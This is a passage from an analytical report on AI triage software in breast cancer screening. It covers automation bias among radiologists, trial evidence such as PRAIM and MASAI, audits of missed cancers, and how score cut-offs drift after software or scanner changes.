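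Changing what happens after the X-ray seems to matter more. In an earlier, much smaller trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In LungIMPACT, only 172 CTs took place on the same day as the X-ray, although national guidance recommends it.

### Same-day tests for high-risk mammograms

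Two American studies from 2026 applied this idea to breast screening, where a recall normally means another visit. Software can pick out women whose scans should be read immediately, while they are still at the clinic, so any further imaging can be done during the same visit.

Diana Miglioretti and colleagues tested how well this selection would work on 3,468 stored tomosynthesis exams, according to AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. For each of two commercial programs, the highest-scoring 2% of exams contained half of the 20 cancers found at screening. With only 20 cancers, the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to three-quarters. The top 2% contained about 10 cancers in 69 exams, so roughly one in seven women selected for an immediate reading would have cancer. It also contained fewer than a tenth of all recalls, so most women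 who needed more imaging would still have to come back.

Researchers in San Francisco put a similar plan into practice, as ICT&health reports in *AI triage tool reduces waiting times for breast cancer diagnosis* (2026). They used Mirai, the risk model that Bernstein and colleagues had studied on stored exams, to select 525 of about 4,100 women. The hospital offered these women an immediate reading and, if needed, further imaging the same day. Diagnostic evaluation, which had taken several weeks, now took about an hour. Among women with cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from more than two months to less than ten days.

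These savings are far larger than any from reordering a worklist alone, because the hospital also reorganised the appointments that followed. But imaging and biopsy appointments also form a queue, so, as with the 60 head CTs, if the selected women take existing appointments, other women will wait longer. ICT&health gives no waiting times for women below the cut-off, some of whom will also have cancer. A hospital that copies the plan should measure waiting times for both groups.

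### The American rules for triage software

The FDA created a category for triage software in February 2018, when it authorised ContaCT, a program that looks for signs of a stroke. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software may alert named clinicians to a scan that seems urgent, but it may not mark a spot on the image or remove a scan from the reading queue. It works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases".

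The rules therefore assume that a patient whose scan gets no flag still receives normal care. Their scan does get a normal reading, provided that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they otherwise would. Their wait is also unchanged if the alert goes to a specialist who would not otherwise be reading from that queue. But if the alert goes to a radiologist who is reading from the queue, and they read the flagged scan first, patients whose scans were ahead of it wait longer.

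The FDA's list of risks for this software includes delays for patients whose urgent findings it misses and for other patients whose scans move down the queue. The FDA requires manufacturers to test the software, describe its limits on the label and show that it provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review for prioritised images. It does not specifically require them to measure how much longer the other scans wait. A buyer should ask for that measurement, or estimate the delay with a queueing model using the hospital's own staffing and workload.

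On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt triage and notification programs, as well as programs that help with detection and diagnosis, from clearance. AuntMinnie reports that the agency pointed to its experience with one class of detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, it had put every application that it eventually cleared on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a product on the market. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the FDA was concerned about the limits of monitoring software after its sale. Each new triage program therefore still needs clearance, and the rules on what manufacturers must measure have not changed.

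## How radiologists read after software has sorted the exams

Radiologists may look less carefully at an exam that software has already labelled normal. PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, has the most data on this from routine work. Smaller experiments have tested it more directly by giving radiologists wrong advice.

### What happened in PRAIM

Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each exam, and each independently chose between their usual viewing software and Vara's. Exams for which at least one reader submitted the report in Vara's viewer formed the AI group (260,739 women), and the rest formed the control group (201,079). In 59% of the AI group, only one reader used Vara's viewer, and the other did not see its results.

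In the AI group, 59% of exams were tagged "normal", and Vara's viewer showed the tag in the worklist before anyone opened the exam. Another 1.5% qualified for the safety-net alert, which marked the suspicious area.

According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, after statistical adjustment. That is 17.6% more (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with almost the same recall rate. More than half of the difference was in situ cancer, which radiologists found in 1.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group. The rates for invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

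Much of the gain seems to have come from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. The researchers write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong because the second reader may have flagged some of them anyway. In Norway, nearly a quarter of the cancers found at screening had a normal score from one of the two radiologists. The German radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and follow-up is needed to learn how many of those women had cancer.

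Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams, compared with 30 on exams with no tag or alert and 99 on those in the alert category. The tagged exams were also the easiest, so radiologists would probably have spent less time on them anyway, and the short reading times are not necessarily a sign of carelessness. The researchers could measure reading times only in the AI group, so they do not know how long similar exams took without a tag.

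### Readers who switched viewers

The tags also affected which software radiologists used. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists read all the exams tagged normal in Vara's viewer, which had a separate tab for reading them in quick succession, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, which helps with suspicious exams. Another was that colleagues at a consensus conference had trouble seeing each other's marks if they had used different viewers.

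This habit biased the planned comparison. Exams that the software would not classify as normal made up 46.7% of the control group and 40.6% of the AI group, so the control group would have contained more cancer even if the software had no effect. The researchers dropped their original analysis and tested several statistical methods on simulated data with the same bias. Only one gave unbiased results with enough statistical power.

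That method, overlap weighting, first estimates how likely each pair of radiologists was to use Vara's viewer for an exam, given whether the exam was tagged normal. Exams that were about equally likely to be read in either viewer get the most weight, and exams from pairs who nearly always used one viewer get very little. The result therefore mostly describes radiologists who used both.

Without the adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and they recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group against 38.4 in the control group. With the adjustment, the gap in detection more than doubles and the gap in recalls disappears. A likely reason for the change in recalls is that the radiologists who favoured Vara's viewer tend to recall more women whatever software they use.

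As a check, the researchers ran a placebo analysis, in which the software could have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a fairly large bias could remain. One possible sign of bias is that, among the exams without a normal tag, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group's untagged exams may therefore have contained slightly more cancer, and the adjustment would remove this difference only if it came from differences between the pairs of readers. The increase in detection is probably real, given how many cancers were found after an alert, but the headline figure makes its size look more certain than it is.

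### Cancers in the exams tagged normal

The software also scored the control group's exams, which makes it possible to compare how radiologists handled "normal" exams with and without Vara's viewer. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts, without adjustment.

| Exams the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
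| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsies | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these exams at about 0.55 times the control group's rate (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.00). At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. One would expect a gap like this if some radiologists saw the tag and looked less carefully.

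The other rows fit that explanation less well. If the radiologists had deferred to the tag, they should have sent fewer of these exams to a consensus conference and recalled fewer women, but they sent about the same share and recalled slightly more. The gap appears only after the recall, when 4.3% of the recalled women in the AI group had a biopsy, against 7.4% in the control group. The readers may have overlooked faint cancers while still flagging harmless spots, or the clinics that used Vara's viewer most may have been slower to order biopsies. Chance could also explain much of the difference between 20 and 25 cancers. Because the radiologists chose which exams to read in which viewer, these counts are only suggestive evidence of deference.

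Follow-up should help show whether the tags led radiologists to overlook cancers. If they did, the tagged exams in the AI group should be followed by more interval cancers than the equivalent exams in the control group. A cleaner test would be to show the tag on a random half of the exams that qualify for it.

Even if deference to the tags made radiologists miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 they found after an alert, but a programme can use the alerts without the tags. The alert comes after the radiologist has decided, and it can only turn a normal reading into a suspicious one. A tag shown beforehand can lead a radiologist to read an exam as normal when they would otherwise have found it suspicious.

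The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, the number of reads would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. As in Córdoba, the gain would have remained because nearly all of it came from exams that people would still have read.

This calculation has a weakness in any programme that shows tags first and considers removing readers later. It measures the benefit of human reading by the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged exams, or one per 7,700 exams. In the control group, radiologists found one per 4,300. If the tags made people look less carefully, the reading will seem less useful than it could be, and the programme may drop it partly because of an effect of its own software. A programme would do better to measure what readers find in low-scoring exams before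 showing them any tags.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, despite visible evidence to the contrary. Researchers can measure it in a laboratory because they control which advice is wrong and how often.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%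 and 45.5%.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes this as a fall in accuracy, but the experiment compared reading with wrong suggestions to reading with correct ones, not to unaided reading. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Still, the gap is so large, even among readers averaging more than 15 years of experience, that it is hard to doubt that wrong suggestions did some harm.

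AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues ran a similar test in Milan with a real AI system. Six radiologists read 200 exams three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

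| | AI recommendation only | Recommendation with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readers followed wrong advice shown before their own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Readers changed a correct decision to match wrong advice shown afterwards | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane suggests that radiologists should read each exam unaided first, although in his own experiment the timing of the software's advice, before or after the first reading, made little difference. An unaided first reading probably helps more when the software can only add suspicion, as with the PRAIM alerts, than when it can also recommend a lower category.

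The heatmaps look more promising, since the error rate halved, but they came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen the exams twice. The way the researchers produced the errors may also be a problem. If they changed the recommendation but not the heatmap, the heatmap still reflected the software's original, often better, judgement, and a careful reader could notice the conflict. When software makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns that explanations added afterwards can raise trust without helping doctors tell right advice from wrong.

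In other specialties, the effect varies a lot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. They did better overall with AI, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in the brain. When the software marked a harmless spot, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

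Experience therefore helps, but how much depends on the task. Wrong advice from people may also mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from a machine or a human expert.

### When the software misses a cancer

These experiments mostly concern wrong suggestions, but a triage system's most dangerous error is a low score for an exam that contains cancer. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that error. It tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 exams without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately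 included 14 cancers the software had missed.

On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it, so the typical reader found 10 of them unaided and 5 or 6 with AI. Each reader viewed the same images both times, so harder cases do not explain the drop. However, all of them used AI in the second round, so rereading the exams may account for some of it.

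Readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. That may be part of the reason, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain losing nearly half of the cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

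Surprisingly, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 normal exams that the software had falsely marked. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. The software had put three marks on a normal exam, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two would have with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, a low score can reduce suspicion even when it comes with a mark, and showing more marks would not necessarily protect against missed cancers.

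### From the laboratory to the clinic

These percentages do not predict what would happen in a screening programme. In the Taib study, the software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, a far higher share than in routine use. Readers in an experiment also know that no patient depends on their answer, and the British readers had little experience with AI. Pesapane and colleagues say that their results show the direction of the effect and whether it can be reduced, not how often it occurs in practice.

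The proportional loss in the experiments is better applied to the few cancers that software actually scores low. In the eye-tracking study, readers with AI found 55% as many of the missed cancers as they had without it. In the Norwegian archive, 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening were in the lowest-scoring 70% of exams. If a "normal" label had the same effect there, radiologists would have missed about 48 of the 107, or 0.8% of the 5,977.

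In PRAIM, the ratio between the two groups' detection rates in exams the software rated normal was also 0.55. Both estimates are rough, so the match is only weak evidence that the laboratory result is about right for the cancers it concerns. The effect on a whole programme is small only because the software misses few cancers that people would find. If it began to miss more, for example after a change of X-ray machine, the effect would grow, and readers might not notice because they look less carefully at exams the software rates normal.

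Radiologists could also defer to the software more in routine work than in experiments. Readers have a chance to become suspicious when nearly a third of the advice in an experiment is wrong. A radiologist in a screening programme may read thousands of low-scoring exams without seeing a cancer, and may not hear about a missed one for a year or two. Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once trials had shown it to be safe.

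Some evidence from another field suggests that habits change within months. Sánchez describes a study at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI during colonoscopy to spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, a radiology department that needs to switch its software off for a while should not assume that its radiologists will read as they did before they had it.

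Sánchez also points out that the evidence for benefit comes from large trials, while the evidence for harm comes from small or weakly designed studies. For a decision about breast screening, the trials should count for more because their results already include any harm from automation bias. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers despite any deference to low scores. But the trials cannot show whether the same software would have helped more if it had displayed its results differently.

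### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Sorting exams also changes how often a reader can expect to find cancer, and people tend to miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this at a large American hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 exams with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of exams with cancer from about 0.3 to 1%, too little for anyone to notice. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 exams in a single laboratory session.

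In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a laboratory session where half of the exams had cancer, they missed 12% of the same ones. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the readers in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when the cases looked like real patients, which would have made the difference they found smaller. That is reasonable, but some of the difference could still come from radiologists expecting a test to contain difficult cancers.

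The usual explanation is that readers change how much evidence they require before they call an exam suspicious. They may be just as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, or the reverse. They also tend to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this effect together with AI advice. They had three radiologists reread 758 old exams from a Stockholm hospital, without telling them that half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

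| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original screening, few cancers | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study readers were different people from the original ones and could not see earlier images, which probably explains part of the drop in specificity. But their sensitivity rose even though they had less information, which suggests that they had noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for calling an exam suspicious.

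The AI's advice then moved the readers back towards the standard of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, which the cut-off on its makers' score matched. The readers changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 57 were wrong because the woman had cancer.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from over-reliance, in which bad advice adds errors with no compensating gain. A shift could be useful if it made readers more alert to cancer in high-risk exams and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The researchers expect radiologists who read a low-risk list to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity.

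The PRAIM readers who switched viewers created such lists themselves. They read the tagged exams in one batch, knowing they would find almost nothing, and then read a second pile without AI, in which more than 1 exam in 100 had cancer. This may have made them more alert for the second pile. If so, the software's sorting helped the control group too, and the comparison understates the benefit of sorting.

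### Why MASAI showed radiologists the scores

Most designers try to limit automation bias, but Lång and colleagues write that they showed radiologists the risk scores in MASAI "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They cite the study by Evans and colleagues, and they expected radiologists who knew the score to raise fewer false alarms in low-risk exams and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones.

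The argument has a sound basis in decision theory. A reader who wants to do the least total harm should recall a woman when

**strength of the evidence > (women without cancer ÷ women with cancer) × (harm of a needless recall ÷ harm of a missed cancer)**

The strength of a finding as evidence of cancer is how many times as common it is in women with cancer as in women without it. At MASAI's safety check, there were about 5,100 women without a detected cancer for each woman with one at scores 1 to 7, and only 13 at score 10. If missing a cancer does 100 times as much harm as a needless recall, the strength of the evidence must exceed 51 to justify a recall at scores 1 to 7, but only 0.13 at score 10. A spot that is 10 times as common in women with cancer would therefore justify a recall at score 10 but not at scores 1 to 7.

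The formula works only if the radiologist's finding adds something to the score, but the software calculated that score from the same image the radiologist is looking at. A radiologist who sees little of concern and is reassured by a low score may be counting the same evidence twice, because a tumour that is hard for the software to detect is often hard for people to see too. A finding that the software could not have taken into account, such as a change since the last exam, deserves more weight. All 14 cancers that Danish radiologists found in low-risk exams were of this kind.

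By the safety check, radiologists in MASAI had found 6 cancers at scores 1 to 7. If the bias had made them miss 30% of the visible cancers there instead of 12%, they would have missed one or two more among 30,464 women. Nobody has measured the prevalence effect in a group where cancer is this rare, so the true number could be larger. At scores 8 and 9, cancer was about as common as in the whole programme (4.7 per 1,000), so a reader who understood the scores would have no reason to be less alert than usual.

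The possible gain is at score 10, where most of the cancers were. A small improvement in sensitivity there would outweigh a large loss at the low scores. This is a good reason to show radiologists the high scores, but a programme could still leave the low-risk exams unlabelled, although radiologists would soon learn what the single-reading list contained.

Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the rate of false positives was the same in both groups. But equal rates don't rule out too much trust in low scores, which would lead radiologists to miss cancers and might even reduce false positives. The overall rate could also stay the same if false positives fell at low scores and rose at high ones, which is roughly what the designers had hoped for.

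In 2023, Lång said in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish team advocates AI risk assessment for breast screening* that the team still had to find out whether the effect had occurred. In January 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported that the team was running the software on the control group's exams to compare the two groups' false positives at low scores and missed cancers at high scores. This should be a fairly good test at score 10, where two radiologists read each exam in both groups, although the AI group also had marks on the images. At low scores, the AI group had one reader and the control group had two, so fewer false positives in the AI group could come from the score or simply from having one less person to flag an exam.

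## Checking for missed cases once the software is in use

A screening programme learns of most of its misses from a cancer registry, which has no military counterpart. The registry records cancers diagnosed in its region, and the programme matches those records to its list of screened women. When the match reveals an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next was due, radiologists can check the woman's old images for signs of it.

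The match is reliable only if the records are complete and accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that some local British databases were incomplete, so known interval cancers had to be added until each service matched its officially reported rate. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Sandler Rahat, Friehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the false-negative rate in screening at an Israeli hospital fell from 13% to 0% in the first year with AI. Registration errors may explain the zero, according to the paper, and only nine screened women aged 50 to 74 had cancer that year. The hospital also had no record of whether radiologists had looked at the software's results. To learn from a miss, a programme needs to store each exam's score, the software version, the cut-off and the number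 of readers.

### Overlooked or new?

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the earlier exams of Swiss women with interval cancers. Three experienced radiologists read these exams, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the cancers were. iCAD's ProFound AI could score 119 of the cancer exams. The radiologists classified 37 of these 119 cancers (31%) as potentially missed, because they would have sent the women for further tests.

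That share is probably too high, because nearly three-quarters of the exams the reviewers read came from women with cancer, and readers call more exams suspicious when cancer is common. The original readers also hadn't overlooked all 37, since they had discussed 23 of them at a consensus conference. Fifteen of the women had further tests that found no cancer, and a different way of assigning readers would probably not have helped those women.

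On a scale of 0 to 100, the software gave the potentially missed cancers a mean score of 54.1 and the others 23.1. About half of the potentially missed cancers scored at least 50, so the software might have drawn attention to them. Of the cancers that the reviewers could not see, 13.4% scored 50 or more. The same share of women without cancer in the manufacturer's reference group scored that high, so those cancers' high scores may have had nothing to do with the tumours, although Subelack and colleagues conclude that the software can identify some of them.

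In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists in Bergen, Norway, reviewed the screening exams together with the later diagnostic images, which showed where each cancer was. Of 46 interval cancers, they judged 8 (17%) to be false negatives, meaning the signs had been obvious. Another 10 had subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified a recall. The AI system, Transpara, scored 7 of the 8 false negatives between 8 and 10, and it marked the right place in 5 of them.

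With a cut-off at 7, the low-risk group would have included 19 of the 46 exams. Only one of those was a false negative, and three more had the subtle signs. A programme that counted every interval cancer below its cut-off would therefore attribute 19 misses to triage, when a second reader could have caught perhaps one to four. The other seven false negatives scored above the cut-off, and two radiologists had missed or dismissed them even though the cancers were obvious.

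### Results that arrive after the software has changed

Interval cancers take two years to appear in a programme that screens every two years, and three years in Britain, where screening is less frequent. Registration and review then add to the delay. In February 2026, after the Danish programme had used AI for more than four years, Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

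A programme can check for missed cancers after one year, but it will find fewer of them. Only 44 of the 119 Swiss interval cancers were found in the first 12 months. Early results also overstate sensitivity. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured Swedish radiologists' sensitivity on one set of exams as 93% with 12 months of follow-up and 73% with 24.

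Cancers that appear early may still be the most useful to review. In Bergen, 19 cancers had left no suspicious sign on the screening images, and 17 of them appeared in the second year. The pattern was much weaker in the Swiss data, where 41% of the potentially missed cancers and 35% of the rest appeared in the first year.

By the time the results arrive, the programme may be running different software. The Danish programme used version 1.7 of Transpara in its early simulations and now uses version 2.1. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The table shows the exams that scored 1 to 7.

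| Low-risk group | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all exams | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers | 61 | 67 |

The update removed two-thirds of the screen-detected cancers from the low-risk group, so a miss rate measured on the old version would be far too high for the new one. The update raised 58 screen-detected cancers to the top score of 10 but lowered 11 from it, including 3 that both radiologists had found at least moderately suspicious. A future update could also make the software worse. The share of exams below the cut-off is the easiest number to watch, but it hardly changed here, even though the low-risk group lost most of its screen-detected cancers.

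Programmes can avoid most of this delay for software updates by running each new version on stored exams with known outcomes before it goes live. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a British study that compared two versions of one product in this way, using test sets from an external quality-assurance scheme. Such sets contain far more cancer than ordinary screening, which makes misses easier to count. However, testing on old images cannot detect a problem with a new scanner.

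### Rereading a sample of low-risk exams

Another quick check is to have a radiologist reread a random sample of the low-risk group. If a proportion *p* of those exams contain a cancer that the radiologist would detect, then

**chance that *n* rereads find no cancer = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

The remaining readers in Denmark found 0.26 cancers per 1,000 low-risk exams. The table uses that rate and the Norwegian average reading time of 41 seconds an exam.

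| Exams reread | Reading time | Chance of finding no cancer | Highest rate still plausible if none is found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 77% | 3.0 per 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 57 hours | 27% | 0.6 per 1,000 |
| 11,500 | 131 hours | 5% | 0.26 per 1,000 |

An audit of 1,000 exams is therefore close to useless for this purpose. It would probably find nothing, and the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, about half the rate at which Norwegian radiologists find cancer among all screened women. Someone would have to reread about 11,500 exams to have a 95% chance of finding even one cancer.

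Finding one cancer would not show that anything had gone wrong, because a few are expected. An auditor would need to reread about 35,000 exams to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). The task is harder if one radiologist already reads the low-risk exams, because the auditor can then find only the cancers that radiologist missed. If a lone reader misses 19% to 44% of detectable cancers, as in the Norwegian archive, the auditor would need to reread roughly 15,000 to 49,000 exams to have a 95% chance of finding one.

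Auditors can find more missed cases per reread by choosing exams that scored just below the cut-off. In the Norwegian archive, the lowest-scoring 70% of exams had one screen-detected cancer per 6,700, but those between the 50th and 70th percentiles had one per 2,400. Auditing only that band would cut the number of rereads needed from about 20,000 to 7,100. This narrower audit would not catch a fault that gave obvious tumours very low scores, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all exams below the cut-off.

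### How a cut-off drifts

A cut-off can stop working properly even if nobody changes it. A new scanner, different image processing, an AI update or a change in which women attend screening can all shift the scores.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a regional British programme in which the vendor's standard cut-off would have led to the recall of 48.3% of women. The researchers set a local cut-off, but the recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines. They had to set a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software, which brought the overall rate down to 13.0%.

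Scores can also shift downwards. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI on 22,673 exams from three scanner models in a Swiss programme. They first applied one cut-off to all exams, then set a separate one for each scanner model.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams flagged, shared cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
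| Screen-detected cancers not flagged | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Cut-off set for that model | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Exams flagged, own cut-off | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

With the shared cut-off, more than a third of the cancers on Philips images would have been in the low-risk group. A separate cut-off for Philips images helped, but 8 of the 33 cancers still fell below it, even though the researchers chose it using the same exams. Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. The manufacturer had licensed the software for all three models, and the people running the programme did not know about the difference beforehand.

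The drop in scores on the Philips scanner is more dangerous for triage than the rise in the British case, because radiologists soon notice extra work but may see no reason to complain when they have less to do. A programme can catch a shift this large by tracking the share of flagged exams separately for each scanner. Among the first 200 exams from each scanner model, one would expect about 10 flags on the Philips machine and about 46 on each of the others.

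A correction that works for one product may be wrong for another. Schurz and colleagues tested three AI systems on Swedish exams and found the opposite pattern, in which a cut-off chosen using Philips images was too high for GE images and would have reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. They also simulated age mismatches by applying cut-offs chosen using one age group to women of all ages. The cut-off from women aged 70 to 74 reduced detection by 2% to 9%, while the one from women in their forties at least doubled the false positives.

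Google's software performed differently in its first live run than in tests on old exams. Its developers set the cut-off using exams from around 2016, then ran the software at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 without showing radiologists the results. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers adjusted the cut-off, the software's rates were 6.7% and 10.0%. They had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human reader, but the rate at the second service was still well above that range.

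The researchers used the recall rate because they could not yet know which women would develop interval cancers. The recall rate is a reasonable early warning, but it varied so much from week to week that a gradual drift would have been hard to see. The whole live run included only 73 cancers, too few to show a modest loss of sensitivity.

### Exams without a score

Software cannot score every exam. In the Swiss review of interval cancers, it could not process 123 of the 242 exams because they came from incompatible older scanners. In the later study by Blum and colleagues, one site's scanner was incompatible until September 2023, which excluded 4,256 exams. The software failed to process another 485, about 2% of the rest, because of missing images or other technical problems.

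Google's software does not accept exams of women with breast implants, or exams with missing or extra views. Under the plan that its developers tested for the NHS, two people would still read these exams. The published counts imply that about 7% of exams are in this group, so replacing the second reader with AI would save 46% of the initial reads instead of 50%.

This is the right default, and MASAI used it too. If a score is missing, for instance because a server is down, the worklist should not treat it as a low score. Programmes should also track the outcomes of unscored exams separately, because accuracy studies usually leave these exams out. A sudden rise in the number of unscored exams may be an early sign that a scanner or an image format has changed.

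### Who has to monitor, and who can stop it

In Britain, the main advice for hospitals is the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). It includes questions to ask the supplier, an example audit of software that detects collapsed lungs, and a section on the effects of AI and scanner updates. These are recommendations and do not have the force of law.

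The NHS has firmer rules about what happens before a change. *Guidance notes for equipment evaluation and protocol for user evaluation* requires a technical and a practical evaluation of new mammography equipment and significant upgrades before the screening programme uses them. That would also be a good time to check the AI's scores, since an upgrade that causes radiologists no problems may still shift the scores. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* calls for those who propose adding AI to provide evidence of its effects on the rest of the screening pathway and a flowchart of how people would move through the pathway.

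Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk AI systems and to suspend one if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Vara's ATMON system should act sooner by returning a site to full human reading. Blum and colleagues recommend that programmes stop using AI on a particular scanner if adjusting the cut-off does not solve the problem.

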